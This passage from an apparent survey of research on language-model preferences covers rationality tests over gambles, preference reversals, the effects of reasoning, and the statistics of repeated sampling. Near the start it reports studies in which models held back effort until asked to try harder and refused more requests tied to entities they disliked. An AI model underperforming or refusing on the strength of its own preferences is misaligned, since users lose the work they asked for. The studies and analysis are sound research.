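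They won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons a tie, so even a real effect of this size would be tiny. To find out whether the setup could detect better writing at all, Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt:

| Difference between the two prompts | Share won by the first version | Clear improvement, out of 28 model–task combinations |
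|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea for maximum effort, against no plea | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% | Not applicable: quality fell |

The models could evidently write better when asked, and they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. But they did not write better for an outcome they had said they preferred. Larger gaps in utility made no reliable difference, and letting the models reason before writing didn't help either. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences "do not serve as behavioral incentives".

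The plea for effort improved the texts in nearly every combination, so the models had been holding back, or at least had not been writing as well as they could. This counts against the explanation that they did their best whatever the outcome. That explanation would otherwise be plausible, because most of the dispreferred outcomes still involve saving a life, and an agent that doesn't mind effort would try as hard to save one life as a thousand. Zhou and Ackerman report that even the promise of saving 1,000 people did not improve on a prompt that mentioned no outcome.

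The models may also not have believed in the sponsor. The best evidence against this is that harmful outcomes, which appeared in similar competition prompts, did affect quality. The models therefore took account of the promised outcome, but they may not have thought anyone would pay for it. Developers train models to withhold help from harmful projects, real or imaginary, so a model could write a worse essay for a fictional bioweapons programme and still treat a promised rescue as fiction. The experiment does not rule out this disbelief, which is probably the best remaining defence of the stronger reading.

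A broader study from the UK AI Security Institute found that the link depends on the behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, measured the preferences of five unnamed frontier models among 72 entities to which a user might donate. They used pairwise questions and, for half of the entities, also asked for a complete ranking. The two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then observed the models in separate conversations:

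- When a user asked which of two entities to support, the advice followed the model's preferences almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.
- All five models refused such requests more often when they involved entities they liked less (0.57 to 0.83).
- On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two models were slightly more accurate when correct answers would earn money for a preferred entity. One model leaned the other way and two showed no clear effect. In the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%.
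- On longer tasks that required tools, including computer security challenges, there was no detectable effect.

The advice result is the most striking but perhaps the least informative, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The high correlation mainly shows that the answers stay consistent when the question is reworded. The refusals are more informative because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Even so, a controversial entity might receive both low ratings and refusals without either causing the other, and Slama and colleagues state that their correlations do not establish causes.

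Slama and colleagues are also careful with the null results. For the longer tasks, they compared only the five most and five least preferred entities, with five attempts per task, which is too few to detect a small effect. Training to be helpful may also push models to do well whoever benefits, hiding preferences that could still matter when being helpful does not determine what to do. Alternatively, the rankings might be associations learned from text that were never connected to effort. The data fit both explanations, and the researchers do not claim to know which is right.

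Zhou and Ackerman's test also faces a conceptual objection. In decision theory, preferring one outcome to another means being disposed to choose it when both are available. The test requires motivation, which is a stronger condition. A translator may prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Failing the test therefore doesn't make a model's original choices less consistent, but it does undermine the inference from those choices to goals that would shape the model's work.

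A test of stability under new evidence can use the weaker reading, because it requires only a pattern of answers regular enough for a change to stand out. A tester who wants to draw conclusions about behaviour should also measure behaviour before and after presenting the evidence. Donation advice and refusals are good candidates because they already track stated preferences. Essay quality is a poor one because it did not respond to those preferences to begin with, so if it stayed the same, the tester could not tell whether the preferences had changed.

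## Checking choices over gambles before giving evidence

A ranking of outcomes does not settle the choice between R and S in the treatment example, so before showing any evidence, a tester should also check whether one set of utilities can explain the model's choices among gambles with stated chances. Suppose a model chooses a 40% chance of 100 over a sure 50, but in another conversation chooses the sure 50 over a 70% chance of 100. If nothing has a utility of 0 and 100 has a utility of 1, the first choice implies that 50 has a utility of at most 0.40, and the second implies at least 0.70, so no single utility fits both. If this model then reads the favourable report and still picks S, the tester can't attribute that choice to a failure to update, because the theory made no definite prediction for this model.

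No model passes every check, so the useful result is how often a model fails. If 30% of a model's answers conflict with each other both before and after it sees the evidence, the evidence has not made the model less consistent, but a tester who skipped the first measurement might conclude that it had.

### Dominance, transitivity and continuity

The easiest check is for dominance. One gamble dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. For example, a 60% chance of $100 dominates a 50% chance of $100. A model that picks the dominated gamble has probably misread the question, and its answers to harder questions will be weak evidence of its preferences.

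Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested dominance and five other conditions on twelve models that answer without first writing out any reasoning. Each question described investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary, and the model replied with a single label. They read the internal scores that determine each label's probability for open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, and sampled repeated answers from proprietary models.

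The models passed the dominance test perfectly or almost perfectly, favouring portfolios with higher returns and less risk. Buchanan and Foster note that rationality doesn't strictly require this, because an expected utility maximizer who likes risk could prefer the riskier portfolio. The two $100 tickets avoid that problem. The models did equally well on transitivity. Buchanan and Foster asked about each pair in a separate prompt and scored only the triples in which two answers implied a third.

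Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Tak and colleagues test this by offering a sure $20 against a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, raising p from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model switches to the lottery only once. The switching point also reveals the utility of $20. On a scale where $10 is 0 and $30 is 1, a model that switches at 70% gives $20 a utility of 0.7.

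However, in their example prompt for this test, Tak and colleagues tell the model to maximize its monetary gain. With that instruction, the test measures how well the model does arithmetic and follows instructions more than its own attitude to risk, so a tester who wants a baseline should leave the sentence out. Buchanan and Foster's continuity test has no such instruction but is more lenient. It requires only that some of the gambles lie on each side of indifference, so a model that switched back and forth five times would pass.

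The switching point also shows how cautious a model is, and so whether a belief of 0.667 should be enough to move it from S to R. Some caution seems to be normal: Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk averse, though to different degrees. They modelled the value of a portfolio as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a positive β means aversion to risk. In their sample question, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and B has 12% and 20%. With the percentages written as decimals, B gains 0.07 in expected return and adds 0.0419 to the term in brackets, so a model should choose A only if its β is above 0.07 / 0.0419, or about 1.67.

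Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have a chosen β, and its choices matched the target closely. A tester could use a model like this to check a stability test, because they would know its utility function in advance.

### Independence

Independence requires that if a model prefers gamble L to gamble M, it should still prefer L after the tester mixes each with the same third gamble in the same proportion. The Allais preferences violate this condition. Tak and colleagues count how often mixing reverses the original preference. In their example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases.

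That item is too easy to show whether a model follows expected utility. The first gamble dominates the second, so anyone who likes money picks the first, including the cautious agents in Buchak's theory. A harder item would start with a choice between a sure $50 and a 60% chance of $100. The tester then adds a coin toss that pays $100 on heads, whichever option the model chooses, and gives the chosen option on tails. The new choice is between an even chance of $50 or $100 and an 80% chance of $100 with a 20% chance of nothing.

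An expected utility maximizer who takes the sure $50 in the first choice also takes the matching option in the second, because heads pays the same either way. Buchak's agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to money switches, because it values the options at 50 and 36 in the first choice and at 62.5 and 64 in the second. A model that consistently switches this way violates expected utility theory, but its preferences may still be stable. A tester can still use Buchak's formula to predict what the model should do after new evidence.

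Buchanan and Foster's sixth condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, has a confusingly similar name but concerns the set of options offered rather than mixtures of them. If a model picks A over B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and adding a third portfolio that is worse than both should leave those odds unchanged. Their index is 1 when the odds stay the same and falls towards 0 as the change in odds grows. If the third portfolio made the odds even, the index would be 0.8.

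This was one of the two weakest results across the twelve models. The other came from a test that shows the same portfolio under two labels, which models should choose equally often. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, and that the instability is visible only when two options are close. A strict expected utility maximizer needs only a stable order, so a shift in the odds is a milder failure than a cycle. But it is a serious problem for a test of new evidence, which often looks for exactly this kind of shift. The remedy is to keep the menu the same before and after the evidence.

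### Choosing a gamble and naming its price

Expected utility theory gives each gamble one value, so a model that picks one gamble over another should also ask a higher price to sell it. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic found in the 1970s that people often break this rule. For instance, a person might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 30% chance of $30 but ask a higher price for the second, although both are worth $9 on average.

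A recent preregistered experiment repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles. Each pair had a safer gamble that was likely to pay a modest amount and a riskier one that might pay much more. For each pair, each model answered three questions ten times each, in separate conversations: which gamble it would choose, what price it would sell the safer one for, and what price it would sell the riskier one for.

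Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and q the probability that a price drawn at random for the safer gamble is higher than one drawn for the riskier gamble, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is then

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q.

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The experiment compared the lowest and highest reasoning settings, which control how much working a model does before it answers. When the prompt gave probabilities as decimals, the averages over the four models were:

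| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Lowest inconsistency possible with these answers | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The conflicts are hard to attribute to noise, even though the inconsistency rate of 48.4% is close to the 50% that a model would have if it flipped a coin for every answer. Coin flips would produce the two kinds of conflict equally often, but here one was about four times as common as the other. The last row is also hard to explain as noise, because it gives the disagreement that would remain if choices and prices were paired as favourably as possible, which would be close to zero for coin flips.

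Inconsistency was low on eight extra pairs in which one gamble dominated the other, so the models could compare gambles when one was plainly better. The conflict arose when one gamble had the higher probability of winning and the other had the larger prize. A choice question may draw more attention to the probability, and a question about dollars may draw more attention to the prize, but the experiment could not confirm this. No conversation contained both a choice and a price, so a model might be consistent within each conversation and differ between them, much as Chawla and colleagues propose for rankings of outcomes.

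Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, measured a similar disagreement in dollars. They gave six models a description of a customer's tastes and asked what the customer would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In some questions, they asked for the highest price the customer would pay for an item. In others, they showed two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the customer indifferent between the two.

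The two types constrain each other. Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $400 for flight X and $300 for flight Y. If X costs $350 and Y costs $200, the customer gains $50 from X and $100 from Y, so Y could cost $50 more before the two were equally good. If the model answers $20 when asked directly how much more Y could cost, the two methods disagree by $30.

Ford and colleagues give every item whatever dollar value makes the answers fit best, then compute the typical error that remains:

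T = √(average of (mean answer − answer implied by the fitted values)²).

In the flight example, the best fit puts X at $410 and Y at $290. Each of the three answers is then off by $10, so T is $10. The fit spreads a $30 conflict over three questions, so T can be much smaller than the disagreement among the answers.

Ford and colleagues collected 15 answers to each question and resampled them to find out how large T could get by chance. They ran nine tests on each model, one for each combination of three domains and three customer descriptions. After correcting for the number of tests, they rejected consistency in all nine tests for five of the models and in four of the nine for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B. Averaged by model and domain, T ranged from 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and from 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure,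 with only three rooms at three prices each, so the larger values for hotels do not show that models understand hotels less well.

Most of these conflicts were about how much better one offer was, not which was better. The two methods clearly supported opposite choices in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. These numbers may not apply directly to gambles, because the models were judging a customer's preferences rather than their own, and none of the items involved a stated risk. Ford and colleagues also assume that each dollar added to an offer's price lowers its value by exactly one dollar, which would not hold for a customer on a tight budget.

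The word "price" can mean either a buying price or a selling price, and a model may give different amounts for the two. Tak and colleagues asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell a mug or a notebook and the highest price at which they would buy one. People usually demand more to sell an item than they would pay for it, but without emotional prompting, all the models tested gave higher buying prices than selling prices. A tester who uses prices should therefore use the same kind throughout.

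### Comparing a gamble with its outcomes

The most direct check compares a gamble's utility with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries in their forced-choice questions, fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were one more outcome, and compared it with the weighted average of its outcomes' fitted utilities. For a lottery with even chances of $100 and nothing, the fitted utility should lie halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing.

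They found that the average error shrank as models became larger. The same happened with implicit lotteries, in which the prompt describes an uncertain event but gives no probabilities. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should equal the average over the individual Democrats who might win. Across models, the error on implicit lotteries correlated at −0.68 with scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

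These results support the idea that the fitted utilities measure more than a ranking, because the gaps between them predicted the value of lotteries better in more capable models.

But a shrinking error can still be large, and its size means little without a baseline. Suppose that nothing has a fitted utility of −1 and $100 has a utility of 1, so a 50% chance of $100 should have a utility of 0. A model that only ranks the lottery above nothing and below $100 could place it anywhere between them. If it did so at random, its average error would be 0.5, much smaller than the gap of 2 between the outcomes. Part of the improvement with scale could therefore come from larger models learning to respect dominance. To show that a model averages utilities, a tester would need to find an error well below 0.5 in this example and also test lotteries with other chances, such as 10% and 90%.

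The average error can also be the same for a cautious model that places every lottery a little too low and a model that places half of them too high and half too low. The first model's errors are systematic, and Buchak's theory could describe them, but the second's may have no pattern. The signs of the errors would distinguish the two cases.

Implicit lotteries more closely resemble a test with new evidence because the model has to supply the probabilities itself, but this also makes the results harder to interpret. If the tester assigns a candidate a 50% chance of winning and the model assigns 60%, the tester will measure an error even if the model is perfectly consistent. A small error also doesn't prove that the model is averaging over outcomes, since it might rate "A Democrat wins" and "this particular Democrat wins" similarly because of their similar wording and political associations.

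Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed that objection with a further experiment. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. For example, one starting situation might lead to the good ending 70% of the time, and the other 20% of the time. In larger models, the utility of each starting situation was closer to the average utility of its endings, weighted by their probabilities. The fit became poor when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities in this calculation. Similar wording alone probably wouldn't explain that result, but a model could still have learned that certain situations are good without working out why.

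### The same outcome in stronger and weaker versions

In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar challenge the broader claim that larger models have coherent values. They argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that the harder test is whether the choices extend sensibly to new cases. They took outcomes from the list used by Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder.

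One ladder is based on "A human is happy for ten minutes". MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation of the same study, lists all seven versions. At the bottom, the person feels a faint flicker of contentment. Near the top, they are as happy as they have ever been, and on the last step they are happier than that. The happiness always lasts ten minutes, so only its intensity changes.

The models first compared the steps of each ladder with one another. They chose the better version 97.3% of the time, averaged over the configurations with results. They then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives from outside the ladder, answering each question 20 times. A model should choose a more intense happiness over a given alternative at least as often as a less intense one. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, broke this rule when the alternative was saving one alligator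 from death. It chose the happiness less often at the fourth step than at the third, and at the seventh than at the sixth.

Ajayi and colleagues call a set of seven choice rates monotonic if the rate never falls from one step to the next. Across 100 ladders and 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sets were monotonic. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. Larger models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning.

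Much of the gap between 97.3% and 59.5% comes from the scoring, because a single dip anywhere in the sequence makes all seven rates fail. If each of the six steps upward had a 92% chance of avoiding a dip, independently of the others, about 60% of the sequences would pass. Filtering also favored the 97.3% figure. Ajayi and colleagues discarded ladders on which GPT-5.5 did not reproduce the intended order, so the remaining 100 were clear enough for a capable model to order as intended.

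A dip is not always a contradiction either. A model has a cycle if it prefers mild happiness to the alligator, the alligator to greater happiness, and greater happiness to mild. If the rate at which it chooses happiness over the alligator falls only from 95% to 90% as the happiness increases, it still prefers both levels of happiness to the alligator, and there is no cycle. Small dips can come from sampling noise, and a Thurstonian model with a different variance for each outcome allows larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues found that their strict measure often missed a general upward trend. On average, the closest sequence without dips explained 93% of the variation in choice rates.

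The strict measure can also be too lenient. A model that saves the alligator at every level of happiness has seven equal rates, so it passes. Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves, so some of its high score may reflect alternatives that it always chose or always rejected. Such answers are coherent, but they provide little evidence about how the model values happiness.

The study still exposes a problem that the earlier fits could not, because they never varied one outcome while holding the competing outcome fixed. A test with gambles should therefore use prizes that a model can both rank and trade off consistently, as it usually can with money but may not with ten minutes of happiness.

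### Models that reason before answering

In the price experiment, models were more consistent at higher reasoning settings, and other studies have found similar results. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on three pairs of gambles. It varied the order of the options, whether results were described as gains or losses, the kind of explanation requested, and whether the probabilities were stated or replaced with a list of past payoffs.

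The models fell into two groups. Among the frontier models, the choice rates of three reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent that always maximizes its expected payoff. For four conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. For a group of 360 people, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people tend not to maximize expected payoff.

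A model can be consistent without maximizing expected payoff, for example by being steadily cautious. A better clue to consistency is how well one fixed rule predicts a model's choices. Ge and colleagues fitted a rule from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which people may distort probabilities and respond differently to gains and losses. Its predictions correlated with the choices of the three reasoning models at 0.96 to 1.00 and with those of the four conversational models at 0.55 to 0.87. When a list of past payoffs replaced the stated probabilities, the correlations were 0.94 to 0.98 and 0.45 to 0.58. The reasoning models' choices were therefore more regular, as well as closer to maximizing expected payoff, although three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for a general claim.

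Showing a model lists of past payoffs resembles giving it evidence, because the model has to estimate the probabilities itself. A change in its choices is not necessarily an error. If a gamble has a 70% chance of winning but its list happens to show 15 wins in 20 plays, a sensible reader might well estimate more than 70%.

Tak and colleagues found that models scored higher on tests of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence when they reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched sharply from choosing the sure sum to choosing the gamble at about the point where the gamble became worth more on average. Models without reasoning often gambled at about the same rate whatever the gamble was worth.

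The benefit is not universal. Ajayi and colleagues ran six models both ways on their ladders, and one became less consistent:

| Model | Monotonic without reasoning | Monotonic with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

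Reasoning usually helps, but what it adds is less clear. On gambles for money, a model can calculate the expected payoff of each option and pick the larger, which makes its choices consistent whether or not it has stable values. Ge and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. They compared related open models and identified training in mathematical reasoning as the main difference between the two groups.

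Calculation helps less when the outcomes have no natural numerical values. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on ladders about religion. So a model that passes every test with dollar prizes may still fail when contested values replace the dollars.

The comparisons also change more than the amount of reasoning. In the price experiment, the highest settings produced about ten times as much visible text on average. Length can't be the only cause of the greater consistency, because Gemini's answers became more consistent without getting longer. Ajayi and colleagues changed the prompt as well as the reasoning setting, so their table shows the combined effect.

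### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from defining completeness in different ways. Mazeika and colleagues consider a model's preferences more complete when the model is more decisive and gives the same answer across different presentations. Tak and colleagues count a violation when a model cannot decide or changes its answer with the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster check only whether the model replies with one of the labels offered, and treat sensitivity to labels as a separate failure. A model that always answers "A" would therefore do badly on Tak and colleagues' test but perfectly on Buchanan and Foster's.

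This helps to explain an apparent conflict in findings about models that don't reason. Tak and colleagues conclude that such models often fail basic requirements of rationality, while Buchanan and Foster report that they satisfy dominance, transitivity and continuity almost perfectly. The models also differ, since Tak and colleagues' detailed results are for small open models, while Buchanan and Foster included proprietary ones. And a portfolio described by two numbers is easier to rank than the moral dilemmas among Tak and colleagues' questions.

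The response format matters as much. A forced choice doesn't record how strongly a model prefers one option, so a model can choose consistently across thousands of pairs and still name prices that conflict with those choices. The standard for passing matters too. Mazeika and colleagues report an average error that falls with scale, and an average allows for many small mistakes. Ajayi and colleagues count a whole sequence as a failure if it contains a single dip, so both findings can be true of the same model.

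These studies can't guarantee that a model will choose consistently in every later test, so the tester has to run the check with the same prizes, response format and reasoning setting that will be used after the evidence. In the treatment example, the tester would offer the model a sure 50 or a ticket for 100, repeat the offer at many stated chances of winning, and use the same wording as the later choice between R and S. If the model switches from the sure 50 to the ticket only once, say at 60%, it should later pick R whenever its belief that the treatment works is above 0.60. If it switches several times between 40% and 70%, the tester can't predict its choice at a belief of 0.667 and needs evidence strong enough to move the belief well outside that range.

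## Measuring variation between repeated samples

Suppose a model picks option A 60% of the time and option B 40% of the time, and a tester asks it once before showing it a report and once after. Even if the report has no effect, the two answers will differ with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so almost half of such tests would wrongly show a change of preference. For a model that picks A 90% of the time, the figure would be 18%.

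People also choose differently when offered the same choice repeatedly. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes a 1951 study in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same gambles up to 14 times over several weeks. One person always refused a gamble when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted it at 16 cents. For the prizes in between, the acceptance rate rose from 7% to 93%. Economists have since developed ways to distinguish this kind of noise from unstable preferences, and many of these methods also work on language models.

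### Temperature and rounding

The software that runs a model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text from a score. It first divides the scores by the temperature, T, so that

P(A) / P(B) = exp((score of A − score of B) / T).

If a model picks A 60% of the time at temperature 1, the odds of A are 1.5 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which raises the probability of A to 69%. At temperature 0.2 the probability is 88%, and at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) the model picks A every time.

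Zhou and Ackerman's greedy answers could have hidden a large fall in a choice probability, because a fall from 99% to 51% would leave every answer unchanged. Greedy answers can also exaggerate a tiny fall, because a text that lowers the probability from 51% to 49% flips every answer.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of its examples, the probability of a given answer is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions, with an average of 2/3. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. This removes the noise within each question, but it biases the average upward to 3/4 and increases the variance across questions about fivefold.

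Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by He and Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many requests other users are sending at that moment.

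According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences can change the chosen piece of text when the top two scores are close, as they are when a model is nearly indifferent between A and B. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a single prompt, which was given to the small model Qwen3-8B by itself and in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches gave the same output as the prompt run by itself, but in a batch of eight identical prompts the output diverged at the 58th piece of text. This shows that the effect can happen, but a test of one prompt can't measure how often it does.

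Rounding differences are more likely to affect a long chain of reasoning than a one-letter answer, because they can change any of the thousands of tokens in the chain. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In a common low-precision number format, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. It hardly varied in a more precise format. Testers who run the model themselves can choose the more precise format. Those who use a company's server should send the "before" and "after" questions in random order over the same period, so that changes in server load affect both equally.

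### How many answers are enough

If a model picks A in a share p of n independent answers, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). If it picks A in 60 of 100 answers, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

Suppose the model picks A 60 times out of 100 before the report and 72 times out of 100 after it. Pooling the two gives 66%, so if nothing had changed, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.66 × 0.34 × 2/100), or 6.7 points. The observed difference of 12 points is 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). That doesn't meet the usual 5% standard for showing a change. The tester can't conclude that the preference is stable either, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1 to 25 points and so includes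 large changes.

It is better to choose the number of answers in advance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, uses a standard approximation for two proportions. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% level, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

answers. A change from 60% to 70% takes about 350 per condition. A change from 60% to 80% takes only about 80, but one from 60% to 65% takes nearly 1,500. With the 20 answers per question that Mazeika and colleagues collected, a test would detect the change from 60% to 70% only about one time in ten. That number is adequate for fitting utilities to thousands of pairs together, but far too small for judging whether one particular pair has moved.

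Testing many pairs produces false positives. At the 5% significance level, about 25 of 500 pairs with no real change would appear to have changed. The library corrects for this with procedures such as Holm's, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. The correction has to cover every pair the tester examined, including those with uninteresting results.

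Reading the model's output probabilities avoids repeated sampling. This doesn't work for a model that reasons before answering, because the probability of the final answer letter depends on the reasoning generated in that particular run.

### Asking the model for its own probabilities

To avoid the expense of collecting hundreds of answers, a tester may ask the model to write out how likely each choice is. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) studied such answers in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They described a traveller and a departure airport to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and asked it to assign probabilities to 300 possible destinations. They repeated each request up to 20 times and ran similar tests with restaurants and household products, and with eight other models.

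The most likely options settled quickly. In 36 of the 74 pairs of answers that Huang and colleagues compared, the same five airports were the most likely in both answers. The unlikely options kept changing. For departures from Indianapolis, one answer gave some probability to 19 airports, and 20 answers together covered 32. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this contrast comes from their measure, which rescales the small probabilities to add up to one before comparing them and so magnifies small differences.

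These written probabilities did not predict what the model would choose. When Huang and colleagues asked for just one destination from Indianapolis, all 300 answers at temperature 0.2 were Chicago O'Hare. At temperature 1.0, 97% were O'Hare and the rest were Chicago's other airport. In contrast, the written distributions at temperature 0.2 covered about 35 airports and gave the top five only 58% of the probability.

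The two results are consistent, because someone who considers O'Hare slightly more likely than any other destination should name it every time. A model with a weak preference can therefore have a choice probability of 100% even at ordinary temperatures, and its written probabilities can't replace a count of its choices. To find out how weak the preference is, the tester has to make the alternative gradually more attractive and see when the choice changes.

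Resampling also changed the answers much less than switching models did. The 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama agreed on the top destination for only 30% of travellers. If a company updates its model between the "before" and "after" questions, the update could easily change the answers more than the evidence does.

### More answers or more prompts

A thousand answers to one prompt measure the response to that prompt very precisely. They don't show how the model would respond if the tester had described the same choice differently. Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. With n prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average is

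(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Raising K shrinks only the second term. Suppose that choice probabilities average 60% and have a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts. The variance between prompts is then 0.04, and the average variance within a prompt is 0.20. Three ways of spending 1,000 answers give very different precision:

| Design | Standard error of the average |
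|---|---|
| 10 prompts, 100 answers each | 6.5 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 answers each | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 1.5 points |

A tester who pooled the answers and ignored which prompt each came from would report an error of 1.5 points for all three. With only ten prompts, the error would be 6.3 points even with unlimited answers.

The remedy is a standard error clustered by prompt. The tester subtracts the overall average, s̄, from every score, adds up what remains within each prompt, squares those sums and adds them together:

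SE = √(Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²) / N,

where s_ic is the i-th score from prompt c and N is the total number of scores. If answers to the same prompt tend to err in the same direction, the sums are large and so is the standard error. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. On a set of mathematics problems translated into several languages, which resemble rewordings of one question, it nearly doubled.

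In a before-and-after test, the scores should be changes within each prompt, because this removes the differences between prompts that were there from the start. In this invented example, each prompt gets 50 answers in each condition:

| Prompt | Picked A before | Picked A after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 28 | +8 |
| 2 | 25 | 24 | −1 |
| 3 | 35 | 43 | +8 |
| 4 | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Total | 120 of 200 | 140 of 200 | +20 |

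Overall, the share rises from 60% to 70%. The changes on the four prompts differ from their average of +5 by +3, −6, +3 and 0, so the formula gives a standard error of √54 / 200, or 3.7 points. A standard correction for having only four prompts raises this to 4.2. The overall change is therefore 2.4 standard errors, which with four prompts corresponds to p ≈ 0.10. Treating all 400 answers as independent would give p ≈ 0.04 and make the evidence for a change look stronger. The answers suggest that the model shifted on these prompts, but four prompts are too few to show that it would shift on others. Without pairing, the standard error would have been 14 points, which would have made the test almost useless.

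What counts as a cluster depends on the claim. If the claim is about one pair of outcomes, each prompt that describes the pair is a cluster. If the claim is about a model's preferences in general, each pair is a cluster that includes all its rewordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) takes the second approach in studying how further training changes models' behaviour. Each of its questions about self-interest and human oversight has six paraphrases, and it treats a question and its paraphrases as one independent unit.

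Kaplan also runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. For a preference test, this means collecting the baseline twice and analysing the second batch as though it came after the evidence. If far more than 5% of pairs show a significant change at the 5% level, the standard errors are too small.

The null test also shows how much disagreement to expect. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version disagreed with itself in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. A rate of 7% could mean that the model gives its usual answer to each question about 96% of the time, or that it answers 14% of the questions at random and never varies on the rest. Only repeated answers to each question can distinguish the two.

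### Reversals that noise creates

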